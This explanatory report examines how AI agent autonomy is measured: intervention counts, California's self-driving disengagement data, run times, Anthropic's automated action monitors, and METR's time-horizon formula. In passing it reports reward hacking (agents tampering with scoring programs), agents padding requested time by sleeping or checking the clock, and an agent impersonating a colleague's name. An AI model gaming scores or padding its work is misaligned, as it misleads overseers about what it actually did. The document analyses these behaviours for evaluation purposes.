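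The average time per intervention can rise even if no single kind of problem gets harder. For example, if supplying a missing fact takes two minutes and diagnosing a failed experiment takes twenty, five interventions of each kind take 110 minutes. If a better agent no longer needs the missing facts, the number of interventions halves, but the total time falls by only 9 percent, to 100 minutes, and the average rises from 11 minutes to 20. These times are invented, but the even mix is plausible because context and diagnosis were about equally common in *Atria Dawn*.

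Much of the human work also happens outside interventions. To estimate how much AI speeds up research, Kwa would measure the time people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves, using detailed records such as code editor logs or screen recordings. If writing the instructions for the 40-hour project takes one hour and checking the result takes three, the project takes five human hours with the older agent and eight with the newer one, including interventions. In a 40-hour week, a researcher could supervise eight such projects with the older agent but only five with the newer one. Halving the older agent's interventions from ten to five would reduce the human time per project from 5 hours to 4.5, or by 10 percent.

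The number of interventions still matters for speed. If an agent waits three hours on average for a person to respond, ten interventions add 30 hours of waiting and two add six. A laboratory short of researchers would care most about the total hours people spend on interventions, while one in a hurry might accept longer interventions if there were fewer of them.

### What happened when California counted interventions

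California introduced a similar measure for self-driving cars. From 2014, companies testing them on public roads had to report annually on their test miles and every disengagement. A disengagement occurred when the car detected a failure and left autonomous mode, or when safety required the driver to take control. In 2020 Claims Journal described these self-reported figures as the only standardised measure of the technology.

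Companies used disengagement rates as evidence of progress. Waymo (2019) announced that its rate had halved in 2018 to one disengagement per 11,017 miles. But *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, a commentary by the law firm Fenwick, quotes Waymo as saying that the measure "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology.

The disengagement rate depended heavily on where a company drove. According to *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, Waymo had 0.2 disengagements per 1,000 miles in an earlier reporting period. The car-parts maker Delphi had 178 in 3,125 miles, or about 57 per 1,000. Of Waymo's 124 disengagements, 112 were on local streets, so a company could probably improve its rate by driving more on highways. The Fenwick commentary argues that the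 measure encouraged testing in easier conditions. An AI company could likewise lower its intervention rate by giving agents easier projects.

A company with few interventions could also still have accidents. Consumer Watchdog reported that another company, Cruise, drove 26 percent of the test miles in one period but was involved in 21 of the 27 crashes. In two months Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements. It attributed its record partly to San Francisco's difficult traffic. Other drivers may have caused many of the crashes, since 58 percent of the self-driving crashes reported in California between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. Even so, a crash in which nobody took control counted as zero interventions, as would a research agent's unnoticed mistake.

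Drivers' attitudes also affected the figures. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that disengagements may fall as drivers come to trust a car, even if the car has not changed. A study cited in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found that disengagements by the cars had decreased while those by drivers remained high, which the researchers interpreted as a lack of trust. This comparison was possible because the records showed who ended autonomous mode. Intervention counts for research agents could similarly separate the agent's questions from human interruptions.

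California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that the state never intended the reports for ranking companies. The reports left out simulation, testing outside California and cars operating under commercial deployment permits. Anthropic's study of 400,000 interactive sessions similarly excludes automated runs, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and in which people are presumably least involved.

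*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the reports that event counts support a comparison between systems only if the systems had similar opportunities to produce those events, under similar conditions. The paper accepts that such data can still help to monitor a single system, although changes in its users or tasks can distort the trend.

In April 2026 California abolished the disengagement reports. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes what companies must report instead, including miles driven, system failures that made a test driver take over, and braking harder than a fixed limit. If a driverless car gets stuck in traffic and a person has to move it, the company must also report how many minutes the car was stuck. For research agents,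 a company could similarly log the minutes of human work per hour of task length and audit a random sample of finished projects for errors that nobody caught during the run.

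## What does time spent working without supervision show?

A log of when people worked with an agent also gives its run times, which are the gaps between those periods. Run time is easy to measure, but it depends on the agent's speed, its instructions and its user's settings as well as on what the agent can do.

### Run time, agent hours, tokens and task length

Suppose someone wants 1,000 separate maths problems solved, each of which would take a skilled person an hour. For each problem, an agent needs 15 minutes and writes 50,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and produces). One agent could solve all the problems in a row, or 1,000 copies could solve one each.

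| | One agent, all in a row | 1,000 agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| Run time | 250 hours | 15 minutes |
| Total agent hours | 250 | 250 |
| Tokens written | 50 million | 50 million |
| Task length | 1 hour | 1 hour |

A company could set a record for unsupervised work by having its AI system solve problems one after another, without getting better answers.

An agent that works through 1,000 independent one-hour maths problems is still doing one-hour tasks, however long it runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a nearly identical example as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. METR defines a long task as a coherent piece of work that can't easily be split among many people. Its typical case is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already failed. If an agent gets 100 of the maths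 problems wrong, the other 900 answers are still right, but a wrong fix in the second hour of debugging can spoil all the work after it.

Total agent hours can grow very large without any single long run. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and contractors, added up the time each person's agents spent working in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 11 June 2026 the total for the median OpenAI employee was 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours in an average day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock or seven running for ten hours. About 29 percent of OpenAI's users had five or more agents working at once at some point that week, while roughly two-thirds of outside users never had more than one.

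Measured working time also depends on how the study counts silences. It counts a silence of up to 30 minutes as work and drops longer ones, because they often mean the agent is waiting for its user. An agent that waits 25 minutes for tests to finish therefore counts as working, but one that waits three hours for a training run presumably does not. Research agents often wait for training runs, so this rule would tend to undercount their working time.

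Token counts have the advantage of not depending on hardware speed. Johnston and colleagues report that the median OpenAI researcher's agents and chatbots wrote more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. But easy work can also use many tokens. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a simulated vending business in which runs exceed 20 million tokens although each decision is simple.

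Task length comes closest to describing how demanding the work is, but people can delegate long tasks that the agent then fails. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold, according to an automated classifier's estimates. That share counts users who submitted such tasks, whether or not Codex completed them.

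### Why a 16-hour time horizon is not 16 hours of independent work

A time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate. For example, an agent with a 50 percent time horizon of 16 hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 hours. METR says the time horizon is not the length of time an agent can work alone, though readers often interpret it that way.

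The agent would probably need much less time. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. At four times human speed, an agent would finish a task that takes a person 16 hours in four hours. METR doesn't publish the agents' own times because they vary so much with the company running the model and the set-up.

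The 16 hours may overstate how long the work takes people. METR's experts start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire would, and METR thinks professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs would probably be faster.

The tests also do not show how long an agent could work without supervision in an ordinary job. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and none of them involves going back and forth with a person. Thomas Kwa of METR considers whether an AI with a three-year time horizon would match a person who gets normal feedback from a manager for three years, or would do the whole job alone. He thinks there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks that would distinguish the two. He describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour, meaning work that has to happen in sequence, that AI can replace with a 50 percent success rate.

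Sixteen hours is also where METR's tasks stop giving reliable results. METR added a warning about this in May 2026, when it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its chart.

### Run times in Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code is the best public source on actual run times. It timed each turn from when Claude began working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable.

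The change was in the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic says the smooth rise may reflect experienced users trusting the agent more, users giving it more ambitious tasks, and improvements to the product.

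Anthropic suggests two possible reasons for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have swapped hobby projects for more narrowly defined work. New users could have lowered the figure without anyone changing their habits. For example, if existing users take a million turns and 1,000 of those turns last over 45 minutes, the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If new users then add a million short turns, only one turn in 2,000 lasts that long, and the 99.9th percentile falls below 45 minutes.

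The newsletter Latent Space read Anthropic's chart as also showing a rebound when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. If the new model caused that rebound, Anthropic's argument from the smooth rise is a little weaker, because greater capability would produce a jump at a release.

Anthropic infers that models can handle more autonomy than users allow, partly from short turns and partly from its own staff's falling number of interventions. The inference may well be true, but short turns are poor evidence for it, because an agent also stops when it has finished. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three agents 222 benchmark tasks with no time limit and nobody to interrupt them. The median run lasted 13 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 6 for its GPT-5.6 Sol. About a quarter of the tasks were exam-style questions, which lowers the medians, but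 the agents could have continued and mostly had no reason to.

### The longest runs that developers have claimed

Developers have claimed far longer runs. Slashdot's *New Claude Model Runs 30-Hour Marathon To Create 11,000-Line Slack Clone* reports Anthropic's claims that Claude Opus 4 ran for seven hours in May 2025 and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran for 30 hours that September while building a workplace chat application. At about the same time, 99.9% of turns in Claude Code ended within 25 minutes, so the 30-hour run was at least 70 times as long as any of those turns.

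Claude Sonnet 4.5's 30 hours of work may not have been a single unsupervised run. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*, reports the company's claim as 30 hours "with minimal oversight", which could include a few human inputs. Each input would restart the count of unsupervised time.

At ten tokens a line and 50 tokens a second, both plausible figures, the model would need about 37 minutes to write the application's 11,000 lines. The other 29 hours could have gone into testing and rewriting, which good software requires, or into repeated mistakes. The claim comes from Anthropic, and neither the hours nor the number of lines shows whether the application worked.

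Anthropic's April 2026 experiment had a firmer check on its 800 hours of agent work, because the agents' results were scored using a rubric that people had written. But the 800 hours were a total across several agents, as were the 71 hours a day at OpenAI. The OpenAI study measured activity, and nobody scored the output.

An outside test can establish both how long an agent worked and how good the work was. In AgentTime, the agent could not reach the timer or the grader, and some instructions asked for up to 60 hours of work. Only four of the 222 tasks had instructions asking for more than 8.3 hours, so there is still little independent evidence on very long runs.

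### When a longer run is worse and a shorter one better

An agent may run longer simply because someone asked it to. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added an instruction to each task telling the agent to work for the full time requested, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. When they asked for 16 times as long on the same task, Astra ran about 12 times as long and Fable 5.1 only about twice as long. The longest request left the score unchanged on nearly two-thirds of tasks and improved it on about a quarter. On one computer-use task, Fable 5.1 scored 36 percent when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100 percent when asked to work for 60. They ran each request only once, so chance will explain some of the differences.

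Some agents filled the time without working. The researchers could classify the transcripts of 158 Astra runs. In 14 of them the agent slept after appearing to finish, and in 74 it rechecked earlier work, though the rechecking may or may not have been useful. On one exam question, Fable had its answer about 20 seconds into the requested 75 and then kept checking the clock until the time was up. An agent that finished a project in an hour and slept for the next 23 would meet a threshold of 24 hours without human input.

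The tools available to an agent also affect how long it runs. In the coding experiments of *Building to the Test* (2026), Claude worked for about 17 to 27 minutes when it had no test program to consult, and for 65 to 221 minutes when it had one, which it consulted 35 to 114 times.

Failure also lengthens runs. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. They describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and achieved nothing. In 95 failed runs they examined, the first error typically came 18 percent of the way through, so most of the run came after it. Claude did the labelling and most of the runs were short, so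 the percentage may not hold for runs of many hours.

Slow computing can also make a run last longer. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that writes 2.5 times as quickly as the regular version. If an agent spends 40 minutes writing and 20 minutes waiting for programs to finish, its run lasts an hour. Fast mode cuts the writing to 16 minutes and the run to 36, although the model and the work are the same. A better model that needed fewer attempts would shorten the run further, and so would one that split the work among several helpers. Anthropic also trains Claude to stop and ask about ambiguous instructions, which ends runs early.

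### What "unsupervised" means when software is watching

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures on how the company oversees its agents. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before the agent could carry it out, usually within seconds. The monitor made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000.

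A separate system, which according to Mint reviews what the agents have already done, flags about 100,000 transcripts each week, and people see about 50 of those. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. These figures imply that it reads 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people see about one in every one or two million through this route.

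If 30,000 agents work continuously, they put in about 5 million hours a week, so the 50 cases amount to one for every 100,000 agent hours. Engineers still assign and correct the work, so this does not mean that Anthropic's agents go 100,000 hours without human input, and the company rates none of the research it measured as fully autonomous. But an agent working overnight on this platform may be monitored only by software, which checks everything it does and can stop it.

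Whether that agent is unsupervised depends on whether software counts as a supervisor. If only human interventions count, a block by the monitor does not interrupt the run. The run would have ended there if the agent had needed an engineer's decision on the same action. A company can therefore lengthen its run times without improving the agent by handing approvals to software, as Claude Code's auto mode does.

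There is a good case for treating the monitoring software as real supervision. A person checking one decision per second would need about 32 years to check a billion. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and a monitor that can halt an action and alert someone helps put people in that position.

But a monitor can miss problems it wasn't designed to catch. Mint reports that Anthropic designed its system to catch immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. An honest mistake, such as comparing a new method with the wrong baseline, is neither and could pass every check. The low rate of blocks could also reflect either well-behaved agents or a lenient monitor. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify its safety practices, which might help to show which explanation is right. Even when a problem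 is noticed, it may not be fixed. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, which came from other systems, an agent or a tool flagged a problem 31 percent of the time, but no response removed the error.

A threshold based on unsupervised time would have to specify whether automated checks count as supervision. If a rule applied once agents worked for 24 hours "without supervision", a company whose software screens every action could argue that its agents are never unsupervised and that the rule never applies to it. If only people counted as supervisors, the same company would come closer to the threshold each time it replaced a human check with an automated one, even if the automated check was better.

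## How does a time horizon combine task length with a success rate?

An agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful, and it can reach a 90 percent success rate by attempting easy tasks. METR's time horizon addresses both problems by tying success rate to task difficulty, which METR measures by task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR has since applied it to many newer models.

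METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, whereas most AI benchmarks get harder by asking questions that fewer people can answer. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a co-author of the paper, pointed out that models can solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can, yet often fail at fairly ordinary chores. METR therefore tries to leave expertise out of the measure by timing people who already have the relevant skills. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that multiplying two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation take about equally long for people who know how, although far fewer people can solve the equation. The two would indeed be equally hard by METR's measure. Rein replied that task length may come closer to capturing how many actions a task requires, though he considers the question open.

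### Timing people on the tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 take a person no more than 30 seconds. Another 97, mostly from a METR collection called HCAST, range from one minute to 30 hours. The other seven are eight-hour exercises in machine learning research from a set called RE-Bench, such as repairing a language model after someone has scrambled part of it. Kwa and colleagues give these examples from across the range:

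| Task | Time for a person |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script from a list of four files | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

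In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, raising the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled contractors to attempt it. The contractors average about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and they earn bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one slow person from dominating the result. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), estimates that using ordinary averages would increase the task lengths by about 25 percent.

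Discarding failed attempts probably leads to underestimates of how long the longer tasks take, because fewer than half of the contractors succeeded on many of them and those who gave up might have needed much more time. When METR treated its contractors as if they were an agent, their 50 percent horizon was about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers the 1.5-hour figure artificially low because contractors could earn more by abandoning a hard task and starting another.

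Some tasks have no human baseline. In the original suite, researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks. In the expanded suite, METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so the upper end of the scale depends mostly on estimates.

### Testing the agent

METR connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns the results. Staff first try the scaffold on a small, separate set of tasks to fix faults in the set-up before the real test. The agent then attempts each of the 228 tasks in six independent runs, for a total of 1,368, and each run has a limit on time and tokens. The 2025 paper used about eight runs per task.

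Software scores each attempt as a pass or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, such as how much faster a program runs, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance. On the RE-Bench tasks, for example, the agent must match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

An agent can pass a task without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. The result is a success rate for each task, such as four passes out of six.

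### The curve and the horizon formula

METR assumes that an agent's success rate falls smoothly as tasks get longer, and that each doubling of task length has the same effect on the odds of success. Going from one hour to two should matter as much as going from eight hours to sixteen. The curve that describes this is:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here S(t) is the predicted success rate on tasks of length t, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the predicted success rate is one half, whatever the slope. METR (2026) writes the same curve using logarithms.

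The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are (h/t)^b, where h is the horizon, t is the task length and b is the slope. Each doubling of task length therefore divides the odds by 2^b. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1. Its odds are 4 to 1 on 15-minute tasks, 2 to 1 on 30-minute tasks and even on 60-minute tasks, which means success rates of 80, 67 and 50 percent. With a slope of 2, its success rate would still be 50 percent on 60-minute tasks but would rise to 94 percent on 15-minute tasks.

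Logistic regression finds the values of h and b that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely. METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that a group of closely related tasks doesn't dominate the result. Four tasks from one family therefore count as much as two unrelated tasks.

To find the horizon at a success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

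1 + (t/h)^b = 1/p

(t/h)^b = (1 − p)/p

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/b)

At 80 percent, (1 − p)/p is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, so the 80 percent horizon is h × 4^(−1/b). With a slope of 1, it is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. A shallower curve widens the gap, so with a slope of 0.5 the 80 percent horizon is one sixteenth of the 50 percent horizon.

The method works only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, as is usually the case with METR's software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), an independent reanalysis, finds that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, though the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Questions about videos are an exception. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82 percent on videos shorter than two minutes and 67 percent on videos of 30 to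 60 minutes. If success kept falling at that rate, it would reach 50 percent only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. That figure would be of little use for judging the model, because a longer video doesn't necessarily make a question harder. METR suggests simply reporting the percentage score in such cases.

### Claude Opus 4.5 as an example

On METR's original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes, or 4 hours 49 minutes. The technology news site The Decoder reported its 80 percent horizon as 27 minutes. These two numbers are enough to recover the slope:

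289 / 27 = 10.7 = 4^(1/b)

b = ln 4 / ln 10.7 = 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.58

With this slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. At a 90 percent success rate, (1 − p)/p is one ninth, and the horizon is 289 × 9^(−1/0.58), or about 7 minutes.

| Task length | Predicted success rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | Calculated from the curve |
| 7 minutes | 90% | Calculated from the curve |
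| 27 minutes | 80% | Reported horizon |
| 1 hour | 71% | Calculated from the curve |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | Reported horizon |
| 8 hours | 43% | Calculated from the curve |
| 16 hours | 33% | Calculated from the curve |

The 90 percent horizon is an extrapolation and could easily be wrong. It assumes that the curve keeps its shape at high success rates, where a few unexpected failures on easy tasks matter a lot. The original suite also had few tasks between about 15 seconds and 4 minutes, so it gave little evidence of how often the agent failed on tasks slightly shorter than 7 minutes. Kwa and colleagues say their data are too limited to measure horizons confidently at very high success rates, such as 95 percent.

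The reported figures are uncertain too. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the 50 percent horizon ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours. On the expanded suite, METR's estimate rose from 289 to 320 minutes. An error that METR corrected in March 2026 had made all its curves slightly too shallow, so the true slope for Opus 4.5 is probably a little steeper than 0.58.

Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon was about 11 times shorter than its 50 percent horizon. For the models in the 2025 paper, it was four to six times shorter, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. METR's average slope for the original suite is about 0.87 when converted to this formula. With that slope and the same 50 percent horizon, Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon would have been 58 minutes instead of 27. The 50 percent horizon alone therefore doesn't determine which tasks an agent can do reliably.

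### Why report 50 percent, and why 80?

METR mainly wanted to measure how fast AI is improving over several years, and Kwa says the long-run trend matters more than any one model's exact horizon. The 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, so either would work for this purpose. Kwa calls the 80 percent figure "kind of an afterthought" that METR included to check whether the trend depended on the choice of success rate.

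The 50 percent horizon is also easier to estimate precisely than horizons at higher success rates. If two analysts agreed that an agent's 50 percent horizon was 289 minutes but estimated its slope as 0.5 and 0.7, they would put its 80 percent horizon at 18 and 40 minutes. The disagreement grows at higher success rates. Measuring those horizons also requires shorter tasks, for which reliable human times are harder to get, and the results are more sensitive to broken tasks in the suite.

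Safety is another reason to pay attention to the 50 percent success rate. Kwa and colleagues say they cannot rule out that an AI system able to do month-long tasks, even with 50 percent reliability, could transform society and potentially cause catastrophic harm. If failed attempts use few resources and are easy to recognise, whoever runs the system can try again. An AI company might accept many failed experiments to get one that produced a much better training method.

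The case for an 80 percent threshold is strongest when someone has to rely on the work. Kwa warns that a 50 percent horizon doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, because mistakes are serious and hard to detect. An 80 percent horizon doesn't show that level of reliability, but it comes closer than a 50 percent horizon, and METR's suite has enough tasks to estimate it at least roughly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses an 80 percent threshold in its work on cyberattacks.

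Opus 4.5 can be described as an agent for five-hour tasks or for half-hour tasks, depending on the success rate required. The longer figure is more relevant to a rule-maker worried about what an agent might occasionally achieve. The shorter one is a better guide to whether a company could replace its engineers, because a company would not keep engineers who failed at half of their assignments.

### What the test tasks leave out

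METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Rein says this is because METR is especially concerned about risks from AI in these fields, developers concentrate on them, and it is comparatively easy to write a program that checks the results. AI may do much worse elsewhere. In 2025 METR found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

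The tasks are also self-contained, whereas much real work depends on knowing a project well. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the code's maintainers on a few problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. In one case, the maintainers needed less than five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, while a contractor needed about an hour and a half. AI agents attempted this task about 30 times and never succeeded. Across the problems, the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than expected from the maintainers' times.

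This makes a time horizon hard to apply to work inside an AI company. If the ratios from this small experiment hold more widely, a task that takes a contractor five hours might take an experienced employee between 17 minutes and an hour. An agent with a five-hour horizon might therefore replace much less than five hours of an employee's time.

Real projects are also messier than METR's tasks. In these tasks, an agent never has to work with other agents, its surroundings rarely change unless it changes them, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as depending on a limited resource or having to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2, and none had more than eight. They estimated that writing a good research paper would involve between nine and 15.

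Messier tasks were harder for agents than their length would suggest. Each additional kind of messiness reduced the success rate by roughly eight percentage points. This figure may not hold for research papers, which lie outside the range METR tested. METR also chose kinds of messiness that it expected to be difficult for the models of the time, so newer agents may handle them better. Messiness did not appear to slow progress. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points on both the messier and the tidier half of tasks shorter than an hour.

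### When people judged the whole result

Automatic scoring can also count unfinished work as a success. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model couldn't see the maintainers' tests, but its code passed them 38 percent of the time. This is close to the success rate of about 43 percent that the formula predicts for 1.3-hour tasks, given the model's 56-minute time horizon and the average slope of 0.87.

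METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand to see whether the projects could use them without substantial extra work. None met that standard, including the four that had passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish these four, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

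The sample was small, and the two projects have higher standards than many others. METR's staff, not the original maintainers, judged the submissions, and they say their repair times are very rough. They also used a basic scaffold, so a better one might have produced more complete work.

A later METR study used more submissions and had actual maintainers judge them. According to daily.dev, a news site for programmers, four maintainers reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code for three projects. They would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed automatic tests, and their overall acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower than the tests' pass rate. They rejected some code for poor quality, and some because it broke something else or didn't do its main job.

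If reviewers also rejected half of Opus 4.5's work that passed the automatic tests, its predicted success rate on one-hour tasks would fall from 71 percent to about 36 percent. It would then have no 50 percent horizon, since even a perfect score on the tests would become 50 percent after review. This calculation is crude, because reviewers would probably reject less of the work on very short tasks, and newer models may produce more complete code. But the scoring criterion can affect a horizon as much as the choice between a 50 and an 80 percent success rate.

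METR thinks it is possible but somewhat unlikely that some of these standards will matter less once AI does most of the programming, because such standards generally become more useful as projects grow. They could matter less because agents have better short-term memory than people and type faster, so agents might manage with less documentation or less tidy code.

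## Why does a threshold look crossed sooner at 50 percent than at 80 percent?

Suppose a rule applies once an agent can do tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours 49 minutes. If the agent must succeed 50 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 triggers the rule, because that is its 50 percent horizon. If the agent must succeed 80 percent of the time, the same model can do only 27-minute tasks, and the rule won't apply until a better model arrives. If horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, the delay can be calculated from the doubling time.

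### The delay formula

Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon would have to grow 10.7-fold (289/27) to reach 289 minutes. Three doublings multiply it by 8 and four multiply it by 16, so it needs between three and four. In general:

delay = D × log2(h50/h80)

For Opus 4.5, the 50 percent horizon is 10.7 times the 80 percent horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If both horizons double every four months, the 80 percent horizon reaches a given threshold about 14 months after the 50 percent horizon does.

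The 80 percent version of a rule triggers 14 months after the 50 percent version, whatever task length the rule uses. Raising the requirement from 50 to 80 percent therefore has the same effect as keeping it at 50 percent and requiring tasks 10.7 times as long. On Opus 4.5's curve, a rule about 8-hour tasks at 80 percent would trigger at the same time as a rule about 86-hour tasks at 50 percent.

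The number of doublings depends only on the slope. The ratio h50/h80 equals 4^(1/b), where b is the slope, so its base-2 logarithm is 2/b. For any reliability bar p, the formula becomes:

delay = D × log2(p/(1 − p)) / b

Opus 4.5's slope is about 0.585, which gives these delays at a doubling time of four months:

| Reliability bar | Doublings after the 50 percent bar | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.4 | 14 months |
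| 90% | 5.4 | 22 months |
| 95% | 7.3 | 29 months |
| 99% | 11.3 | 45 months |

The last row extrapolates the curve a long way. It implies that Opus 4.5 had a 99 percent horizon of about 7 seconds, which METR's data can't confirm.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that 50 percent is a low bar and that nobody knows whether the trend continues at 95 or 99 percent. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates, because the 50 and 80 percent trends have been very similar. If METR is right, agents would still cross the threshold at these higher bars, but two to four years later on Opus 4.5's curve. But if agents kept failing 6 percent of even the easiest tasks for some odd reason, they would never reach a 95 percent bar, however fast their 50 percent horizon grew.

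### Where the doubling times come from

Published doubling times range from about three to seven months, largely because they cover different periods. Kwa and colleagues found about seven months for models released between 2019 and early 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated about 210 days historically, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point.

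When METR expanded its task suite in January 2026, its estimated doubling time for models released since 2024 became 89 days. Some of that apparent speed came from the new tasks, since the trend was faster on the new suite than on the old one. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took into account the change of suite and results for newer models. Both Kokotajlo and Lifland had previously used a doubling time of five and a half months. Kokotajlo lowered his to four months and Lifland to four and a half.

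The pace of growth may change. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a large share of spending on computing power. Others expect growth to speed up. A change in pace would shift the dates for higher bars more. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, starting from four months, Opus 4.5's delay would fall from 14 months to 12 for an 80 percent bar, and from 45 months to 28 for a 99 percent bar.

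Doubling a time horizon may also be harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon has to make almost exactly the second jump. Earlier models' 50 percent horizons passed through the easy range in the years that produced the fast doubling times, so those times may make the delay look too short.

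### Four models and a second method

The ratio between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons varies from model to model. According to METR results reported in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. The company's earlier o3 model had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes.

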